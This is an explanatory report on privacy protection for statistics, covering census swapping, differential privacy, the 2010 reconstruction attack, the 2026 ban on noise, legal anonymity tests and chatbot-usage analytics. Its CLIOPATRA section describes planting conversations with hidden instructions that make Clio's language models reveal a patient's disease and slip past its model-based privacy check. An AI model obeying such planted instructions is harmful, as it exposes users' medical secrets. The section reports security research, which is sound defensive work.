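The US Census Bureau protected data from the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses with record swapping, a heuristic method, and data from the 2020 census with differential privacy, a formal one. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned both methods. US law still makes it a crime to publish census data that identify anyone's answers, so the Bureau now has fewer ways to meet that requirement.

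### Swapping households

Suppose a small town has only one Asian family of four. Before producing tables, Bureau staff could swap that family's location with that of a family of four in another town that has the same number of adults. The tables would still show the right number of people and adults in both towns, but each town would have the other family's races and exact ages. The Bureau targeted households that stood out and kept secret what share of households it swapped.

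For 2010, swapping produced a file of 308,745,538 records, one for each resident. The Bureau considered this file too risky to publish, so it released microdata for only 10% of people and named no area in those records with fewer than 100,000 residents. But it also published tables computed from the same file for individual census blocks, some of which have a single resident. In all, it published more than 150 billion statistics, or almost 500 per resident. Dinur and Nissim's theorem implies that publishing so many statistics makes reconstruction a serious danger.

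### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether anyone could reconstruct individual records from the tables. Most of the team worked or had worked for the Bureau, and John Abowd, as its chief scientist, had led its move to differential privacy, so they had a stake in the result.

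One block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident. One table shows that the resident is White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Combining the tables gives a full record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the team used optimisation software to find a list of people that matches every published total. They reconstructed each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

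A second program calculated how much two lists could differ if both matched the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible. An attacker can therefore be certain of these records without seeing any confidential data. However, these are records from the swapped file, not people's real answers, and they place ages in 38 groups instead of giving exact years.

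Swapping had changed little, though. When compared on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, 96.4% of the swapped records matched the real answers, as did 91.9% of the reconstructed records. When exact age was used instead of age group, 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched.

The team then tried to attach names:

1. **Link.** Take a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and find a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age.
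2. **Infer.** Copy the race and ethnicity from that record to the named person.
3. **Check.** Compare the result with the person's confidential census answers.

They linked 166 million people using lists the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, and 68 million of those links (41%) were correct. When they used accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, they linked 268 million people, 208 million (78%) of them correctly.

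### How much was luck?

Population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that chance could explain most of the matches. In a large block, an invented person will often have the same age and sex as a real resident. If 100 residents are spread evenly over 85 ages and two sexes, a random combination of age and sex matches at least one of them 45% of the time.

Abowd and colleagues reply that such comparisons can match many invented people to the same resident, while their own method uses each record only once. But their results support the critics on the national re-identification figures. Someone with the commercial lists who assumed everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block would have been right about 76 million people, compared with 68 million using the reconstruction.

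Muralidhar raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) and developed it with Domingo-Ferrer in 2023. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities, so the Bureau's matches come from an arbitrary choice among them. This objection does not hold for the 97 million people in blocks where the second program found only one possible list. Even across the whole country, no more than 20.1% of records could differ. The objection still applies to exact ages, which the block tables often do not determine.

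The Bureau's best reply to the argument from chance is that guessing fails for people who differ from their neighbours. If a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is White is right 90% of the time but wrong about the Asian resident, whose answer is the only one the tables really reveal.

Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at 3.4 million people who didn't have the most common race and ethnicity in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with one possible list. An attacker with accurate names and addresses could link 2.4 million of them and was right about 95% of those. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population 20%. (The paper's abstract gives the 95% as if it applied to all 3.4 million.)

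Luck can't explain that gap. It is less clear who could have exploited it. The success rate with commercial lists was also 95%, but only among people whose addresses the Bureau had confirmed in its confidential files. Only 37% of the usable commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group, and a buyer in 2010 couldn't have known which ones. The 95% rate is more realistic for a landlord or a government agency with accurate records.

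The attack revealed only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know. Abowd and colleagues say that the same approach could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they didn't test this. The experiment seems to refute the Bureau's old assumption that tables are much safer than the records behind them, but it doesn't show that many people were harmed.

### The 2020 system

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a method called the TopDown algorithm:

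1. **Count.** Produce tables for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block.
2. **Add noise.** Add a whole-number version of Gaussian noise to the counts at each level.
3. **Fix some totals.** Keep each state's population exact, as well as the number of housing units in each block and the number of group residences there, such as prisons and dormitories.
4. **Adjust.** Start with the nation and work down. At each level, find counts that fit the noisy ones as closely as possible, are whole and not negative, and add up to the level above.
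5. **Publish.** Turn the adjusted counts into artificial records and compute the tables from them.

Because the Bureau adds noise at every level, its counts for large areas are much more accurate than sums of noisy block counts would be. The totals in step 3 have no noise, so the differential privacy guarantee covers only what can't be deduced from those totals.

Published values of ε for this census differ widely because the Bureau gave each part of each file its own budget. The table shows the budgets ρ for the two main files and the equivalent values of ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, calculated with the formula for zCDP.

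| File | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data, people | 2.56 | 17.9 |
| Redistricting data, housing | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| Demographic and housing file, people | 4.96 | 26.3 |
| Demographic and housing file, housing | 7.70 | 34.3 |
| All four together | 15.29 | 52.8 |

The widely quoted privacy budget of 19.61 covers only the redistricting data. It is the sum of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, both calculated with a tighter conversion. More detailed files on ethnic groups had additional privacy budgets.

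At any of these totals, the proof alone protects people very little, so someone had to test the output.

Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data, using the settings for the demographic and housing file, and repeated their attack. They also tried swapping 5% or 50% of all homes. The last two columns are for the same 3.4 million people as before and an attacker who has accurate names and addresses.

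| Method | Records matching real answers | Guesses that were right | People correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 2.3 million |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% | 3.1 million |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% | 1.6 million |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% | 0.15 million |
| Guessing in proportion to the block | – | 20.2% | 0.49 million |

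Under the 2020 system, the attack was hardly more accurate than guessing. This result is much stronger evidence of protection than the value of ε, but it comes from one kind of attack, which used neither tables about households nor statistical methods to undo the noise.

The comparison may also be slightly unfair to swapping, because the two experimental versions didn't concentrate on small blocks, where people are most exposed. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 95% of records matched the real answers after 5% swapping, compared with 74% under the method the Bureau had actually used. The experiment didn't include a well-targeted version with a swap rate between 5% and 50%.

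### Errors from noise and errors from the adjustment

The first column of that table also shows how much accuracy the 2020 system loses for single blocks. Only 8% of records matched in blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with 76% in blocks with at least 1,000. Data users have to combine blocks into larger areas.

The adjustment in step 4 adds a second source of error. Random noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so it tends to cancel out in totals over many blocks, but the adjustment can push counts in a predictable direction. Suppose all 50 members of a minority in a neighbourhood live in one of its ten blocks, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the total of 50 is known almost exactly. About half of the nine empty blocks get a negative count, which the system has to raise to zero. The others get a positive count, and to make everything add up to 50, the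 system has to take people from the block where the minority lives. On average that block loses about three people and the others gain about 0.3 each, so the neighbourhood looks slightly more mixed than it is.

But the adjustment also makes most of these counts more accurate. The typical error in the empty blocks falls from 3 to about 1, because the adjustment rules out negative populations.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) found the same on real data. It examined the noisy counts before adjustment and two runs of the 2020 system on 2010 data. The noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment removed much of that noise and brought the accuracy close to that of swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other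 census errors, although they could be relatively large in places with few people.

States drew their voting districts with the noisy census data, a surprisingly good result for differential privacy given how often critics had predicted the data would be unusable. Before the release, early tests had alarmed many data users, and Alabama had sued to block the new system, but the case was dropped.

### Can swapping be differentially private?

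James Bailie, Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Can Swapping Be Differentially Private?* that swapping and differential privacy have more in common than the dispute suggests. They analysed a version of swapping that selects records at random and shuffles them within groups of similar records. They proved that it satisfies pure differential privacy if one compares only datasets that match on every total the swapping leaves unchanged.

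The shuffle could have produced the published file from any of these datasets, so no output rules any of them out. The swapping rate and the size of the groups determine how much more likely the file is under one dataset than another. If staff swap few records, most stay where they were, so ε is large.

The 2020 system needs the same kind of condition because it also keeps some totals exact, but swapping keeps far more of them exact. If swapping preserves the number of adults in each block, someone who knows everyone else in Alice's block can work out whether she is an adult, whatever the value of ε. An ε for swapping is therefore not comparable with the same ε for the 2020 system. The proof also doesn't cover what the Bureau did in 2010, when it chose households to swap because they stood out. Still, the proof shows that an agency could publish the details of its swapping and calculate a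 guarantee, instead of relying on secrecy.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce issued an order, DAO 216-26, for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026), makes accurate and objective information a primary goal and ranks the permitted methods. The agencies should normally use coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding or combining groups. They may suppress figures only as a last resort. They may not use "noise infusion" for any statistical product, although the order doesn't override other laws.

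The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), this includes swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't simply return to its 2010 methods. But *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders still consider random sampling and probabilistic rounding acceptable. Probabilistic rounding, which might randomly change a count of 7 to 5 or 10, is hard to distinguish in principle from adding noise.

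A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had "undermined confidence in the department's products", but gave no examples when asked, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). At a statistics conference in August, Bureau leaders said that noise is hard to explain to users and that how to balance accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question. Jarosz and colleagues write that the leaders offered anecdotes but no robust research.

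The order followed a political campaign against the 2020 method. In October 2025, Senator Jim Banks claimed that the method had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. This is false, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets. In Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*, even Ruggles, who had criticised the reconstruction experiment, said that neither differential privacy nor swapping could affect how seats are allocated. Bureau officials denied that the order had political aims.

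In *An American privacy emergency*, which many other researchers co-signed, Dwork (2026) argues that the order takes protection back to the early 1970s and will make statistics less useful, weaken privacy, or both. She points out that the Bureau used noise long before 2020, for example in workforce statistics since 2002 and commuting maps since 2008.

Coarsening doesn't always hide what it is meant to hide. In an example adapted from Dwork's, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau never publishes a figure for a single company, only these totals:

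- The two companies in North Bend have 17 employees.
- The two bottling companies have 13.
- The two companies listed on the stock market, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, have 20.

The first and third totals add up to 37, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the 13 bottling employees leaves 24, so the brewery has 12 employees.

Coarsening doesn't necessarily make figures more accurate, either. Rounding every count to the nearest 10 causes a typical error of 2.9, about the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Readers do know that a rounded count is within 5 of the truth. But if someone knows that 14 other people in a village have an illness, they can tell whether Alice has it too, because the published count will be 20 if she does and 10 if she doesn't. And if the Bureau rounded its figures but kept publishing hundreds of them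 per resident, attackers might still reconstruct many records. To protect people without noise, the Bureau will probably have to publish far fewer tables.

### What the Bureau has changed since

The order applies only to new products, and its effects differ widely between them. Most economic indicators already relied on suppression and will hardly change. Two products face more uncertainty:

- **Redistricting data for 2030.** Bureau leaders noted that the last such file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and figures for blocks only in some areas. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable. The Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027.
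- **County Business Patterns.** These figures on local businesses have long used noise. The Bureau is looking for alternatives, which may include giving some users restricted access to more detail.

Accounts of the August conference conflict on whether any data products will disappear completely. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports, based on attendees' notes, that officials confirmed the Bureau would withdraw entire datasets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, says of the same session that no products are being discontinued. Under either account, small places and small groups could still lose much detail.

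The order may also affect which questions are on the census form. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked plans for the 2030 census in which the order is a reason to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main form. A new administration could revoke the order before then, but the Bureau would have lost years of preparation.

The first large survey due under the new rules was the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about topics such as income and housing. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, attributed the delay to the ban on noise and urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem.

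The Bureau published the results on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small numbers with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that any data were missing. Many data users had feared worse, but the test was easy because these one-year results mostly cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, where individuals are hardest to identify. The comparison also looked at which figures were available, not at how well people's privacy was protected.

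The five-year results will be more informative because they also cover small towns and neighbourhoods. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said that it was working towards publishing them in January 2027. But they will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new. The first five-year results with no added noise will be those for 2029.

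## How should a data holder choose a protection?

No single protection suits every release. Five questions narrow the choice:

1. What will the holder publish? Counts and averages over many people stay accurate at a small ε, but individual records don't.
2. How often will the same people appear? Differential privacy lets the holder add up the privacy loss over several releases. With k-anonymity, a second release can undo the protection of the first.
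3. Who will receive it? Nobody can recall a public file, so its protection has to withstand future attacks. A few vetted researchers can instead analyse the real records on the holder's own computers.
4. Which disclosure would cause harm? In a file of HIV patients, membership is itself the secret. In a census, membership is public and only the answers need protection.
5. How accurate do the results have to be? For simple statistics, the holder can calculate the noise in advance. If it would swamp the results, the holder can publish less detail or restrict access.

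It is tempting to raise ε until the data look good enough, and many organisations seem to have done so.

### Values of ε in practice

*Critical analysis of real-world Differential Privacy applications from the last decade* (Del Vasto Terrientes, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) reviews deployments by leading companies and institutions. It reports significant problems in most of them, including weak privacy parameters, chosen to keep the data useful, and inaccurate assessments of the resulting guarantee. It concludes that differential privacy works for answering questions about groups, but that continuous data collection erodes the guarantee and detailed releases lose too much accuracy.

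Two of the reviewers are prominent critics of differential privacy, but many company values also look high against the inventors' own advice. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) quotes Dwork as thinking of ε as 0.01, 0.1 or sometimes ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1). *The Limits of Differential Privacy* lists ε = 6 for Apple's macOS, 14 for iOS 10 and up to 9 for RAPPOR, Google's early system for collecting user statistics. These company values are old, but no accepted limit has replaced the inventors' suggestions. OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project, notes in its deployment registry that few guidelines exist and that the right value depends on the context.

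Many organisations don't use differential privacy. Ted, who works in the field, once expected government agencies and companies to adopt it quickly, but now says they are adopting it much more slowly, if at all.

### Per event, per day or per person

Values of ε are comparable only if they apply to the same privacy unit. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), the unit may be a person, a household, a single event or everything one user does in a day.

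Suppose three companies each advertise ε = 1 for an app that records 20 events per user per day. The table shows the limit on privacy loss for one user's data over a 30-day month, calculated by adding the ε values.

| What ε = 1 covers | Total ε for the month |
|---|---|
| Everything the user does that month | 1 |
| Everything the user does in one day | 30 |
| One event | 600 |

If the events are visits to a support forum for alcoholics, a per-event guarantee hides whether someone visited at 9:14 on Tuesday, but it does little to stop an attacker from learning whether they visit regularly.

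*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) therefore adds up values stated per contribution before comparing deployments. It cautions that the true total may be higher if someone's data go into several overlapping applications. It also raises the concern that organisations with a large ε may use the label "differential privacy" to imply protection the guarantee doesn't provide.

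### Checking a claim

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, March 2025) is meant to help buyers and users judge such labels. It arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid, with the value of ε and the privacy unit at the top. These mean little unless the layers below are sound, including the algorithms, the software and the security of the original data. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in applying the mathematics.

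Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted organisations to disclose similar details, along with the accuracy of the results and any empirical privacy tests. The proposed deployment registry would also record which quantities have no protection and whom people must trust.

So if a vendor advertises "differential privacy with ε = 2", a buyer should ask at least these questions:

- Does ε = 2 cover a person, a day or an event, and does it include future releases?
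- What is δ, if the guarantee allows a small chance of failure?
- Who sees the data before the software adds noise?
- Which totals, ranges or lists of categories come directly from the data without noise?
- Has anyone outside the company checked the code and tried to attack the output?

The question about ranges and categories is easy to overlook, but this mistake broke the guarantee in published software for synthetic data.

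### Legal tests of anonymity

Neither EU data protection law nor the main US health privacy rules require differential privacy. Under both, the test is how likely it is that someone could identify a person, and the data holder chooses the method.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data count as anonymous if nobody relevant could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time, technology and other available information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, published draft guidance on this test, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, in July 2026. Under the draft, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for everyone in the dataset, so a low average isn't enough. The board also warns against assuming that nobody would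 be motivated to identify people.

Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data can be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the recipients of their data, because the data were personal for the agency when it collected them.

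In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Council, which represents the member states, removed the change in a February draft. The Council's May draft also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Talks were still under way in July, as the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) noted, and the existing definition remained in force.

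The EDPB gives three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous. The dataset should contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person, nobody should be able to link its records to other records about the same person, and it should allow no specific and meaningful inference about anyone. A dataset that meets all three is anonymous, and one that fails any of them needs further analysis.

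One check on inferences closely resembles differential privacy. The holder produces the release once with Alice's record and once without it. If an attacker can infer her illness equally well from both versions, the inference comes from general patterns and doesn't count against the release. The study linking smoking to cancer would pass this check. But the guidelines set no numerical limit like ε. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the guidelines, points out that they also don't specify when to use differential privacy, k-anonymity or secure computing environments.

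The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 applies the same test to AI models. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the developer has to show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, directly or through queries. The opinion mentions differential privacy as one technique that can help, and treats resistance to known attacks as evidence that a model is anonymous.

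The US health privacy law HIPAA gives two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and at least the last two digits of the ZIP code, and must not know of any way to identify someone from the rest. Because Safe Harbor is a checklist, a file can pass even if many of its records are unique. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small, and could cite differential privacy as evidence.

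A holder can therefore comply with the law without a formal guarantee. But the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, because new techniques and datasets make identification easier. These developments don't weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

### Clio and Urania

AI companies want to know what people use chatbots for, but the conversations can include medical problems, passwords and business plans. Anthropic and Google have built similar systems to study chatbot use, but Anthropic's uses heuristic protection and Google's uses differential privacy.

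Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system, now called Anthropic Insights. It protects users in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. The system groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private details.
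4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that seem to reveal private information.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right broad category. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private information. Tamkin and colleagues thought formal guarantees were hard to apply because Clio produces free text.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that avoids this problem. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each group's description using only the most frequent keywords. Because this model has no access to the conversations, its text is post-processing and needs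 no further protection.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. The table shows the sum of the four parts of Urania's privacy budget and how many of the Clio-style topics Urania found.

| Total ε | Topics found | Approximate number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | – |
| 17 | 72% | 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | – |
| 5 | 8% | 300 |

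Liu and colleagues call the last setting "high privacy", but ε = 5 would still let an attacker go from even odds to 99.3% certainty. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, so the limit for someone with ten conversations is ε = 50. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the lost coverage to the private grouping method, so a better grouping algorithm might reduce the loss.

A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's descriptions 62–70% of the time. Google's study of how people use its image generator, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026), cites this kind of preference as evidence of Urania's quality. The evidence is weak because the judge gave both systems' descriptions average scores below 1.4 out of 5. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, for example, the Clio-style label was "Russian Language Support and Communication",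 while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might notice such losses more.

Their privacy test was also weak. They tested whether an attack could tell from the output that one sensitive conversation was among 100. The attack had an AUC of 0.58 against the Clio-style system and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. With only 200 runs for each system, a difference that small between them could easily be due to chance.

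### Planting conversations

A stronger attack succeeded against a local copy of Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows a patient's age, sex and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the patient's disease. If groups need at least 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the known details, so that the system groups them with the patient's. The group then normally reaches 50 only if the patient's conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions telling the models to name the disease.

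The researchers tested this attack on 100 artificial medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones on other topics. When Clio ran on Anthropic's models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 patients, compared with 22 by guessing from the known details. A more cautious version of the attack named a disease for 17 patients and was right every time. In a separate test with five known symptoms and four families of models, Clio's final privacy check caught none of the 163 descriptions that exposed a disease.

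Minimum group sizes fail here because they count the attacker's own conversations as if they belonged to other people. Differential privacy already assumes that the attacker may know every other record, so planted conversations don't weaken its guarantee. Against Urania at ε = 25, with Anthropic's models, the cautious attack was right 48% of the time when it named a disease. At ε = 50 this rose to 65%, and with one other family of models to 100%. The noise evidently helped even at an ε that guarantees almost nothing, but not reliably. (Kairouz works at Google and is also an author of *Urania*.)

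The attack is much harder at a realistic scale. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it exposed only 2% of the patients when Clio used Anthropic's models. Random sampling makes the attack harder still. If Anthropic draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the patient's conversation has a 0.25% chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample.

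Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London studied Anthropic's published results for two weeks and couldn't identify any user. They linked one group to a popular open-source tool, however, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. But the Imperial researchers worked from finished results. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers know a study's design in advance and could plant conversations or help someone else do so.

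Sampling makes an attack on a chosen person unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't protect someone whose conversation is sampled along with enough planted ones. Raising the minimum group size makes the attack take more effort but doesn't change how it works.

Much of Urania's loss comes from discovering topics nobody listed in advance. A company that only needs to know how many conversations fall into each of 300 fixed categories can publish a table of counts with noise added. At ε = 1 per conversation, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is negligible in a sample of 250,000. Limiting each user to one conversation would make the same guarantee apply to each user.

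### Restricting access

Instead of adding noise, a holder can also restrict who works with the data. Dwork and Roth hoped that differential privacy would make data widely available without usage agreements or secure rooms, but *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) argues that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot combined restricted access with Clio. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and its staff reviewed every group description before sharing it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the process as slow and resource-intensive. Some questions produced misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying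 conversations.

Researchers who can see individual records avoid that last problem, but the holder has to trust them more. In either case, any results they publish are a new release that needs its own protection.

### Three releases by one hospital

A hospital that wants to publish a yearly table of diagnoses, share detailed records with one research team and release a model trained on doctors' notes would need a different protection for each.

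Differential privacy suits the yearly table well because the table contains only counts and many patients return every year. The hospital fixes a list of 200 diagnoses in advance, counts each patient once under their main diagnosis and adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.2. The noise has a standard deviation of about 7, which is 0.6% of a count of 1,200 but 59% of a count of 12. The hospital should therefore combine rare diagnoses into broader groups.

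A patient who appears in the table for ten years has a total ε of 2, so an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 88% certain of a fact about the patient's records. At ε = 1 a year, the counts would be more accurate, but the ten-year total would be 10. Hiding small counts instead would be riskier, because readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction.

**The research dataset.** The team wants to know which combinations of drugs damage the kidneys, so it needs exact doses and test results for each patient. Noise strong enough to protect individual records would ruin the study. The hospital should remove names and any attributes the study doesn't need, then let the team work on the hospital's secure computers under a contract that forbids identifying patients. Staff should check results before releasing them from the system.

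The contract alone wouldn't make the data anonymous in the EU. The EDPB says a contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures. Whether the data is anonymous for an independent institute depends on whether the institute itself could realistically identify patients. The records remain personal data for the hospital as long as it can identify the patients, so it needs a legal basis for sharing them. In the United States, HIPAA also allows hospitals to share a "limited data set" for research, which may include dates and ZIP codes, under a data use agreement.

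If the team has to take a copy away, the hospital can add k-anonymity with a variety of diagnoses in each group. This makes it harder to find a patient by age and postcode, but the protection still depends on the hospital guessing correctly what the team knows. The hospital also can't include the copy in the total ε for its yearly tables, because the copy has no finite ε.

The public model needs the strongest protection because anyone could download it and test it indefinitely. The hospital could start with an existing language model and fine-tune it on the notes with DP-SGD. The guarantee should cover all of a patient's notes together, not each note separately. The hospital should choose ε, perhaps between 1 and 2, before it sees how accurate the model is, and add this ε to the total for the yearly tables.

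The hospital should then test the model with planted records and check its accuracy separately for rare illnesses. If the model isn't accurate enough at that ε, a more accurate model without differential privacy may be acceptable, provided the hospital keeps it on its own computers for doctors who already have permission to read the notes. The hospital shouldn't publish that model later.
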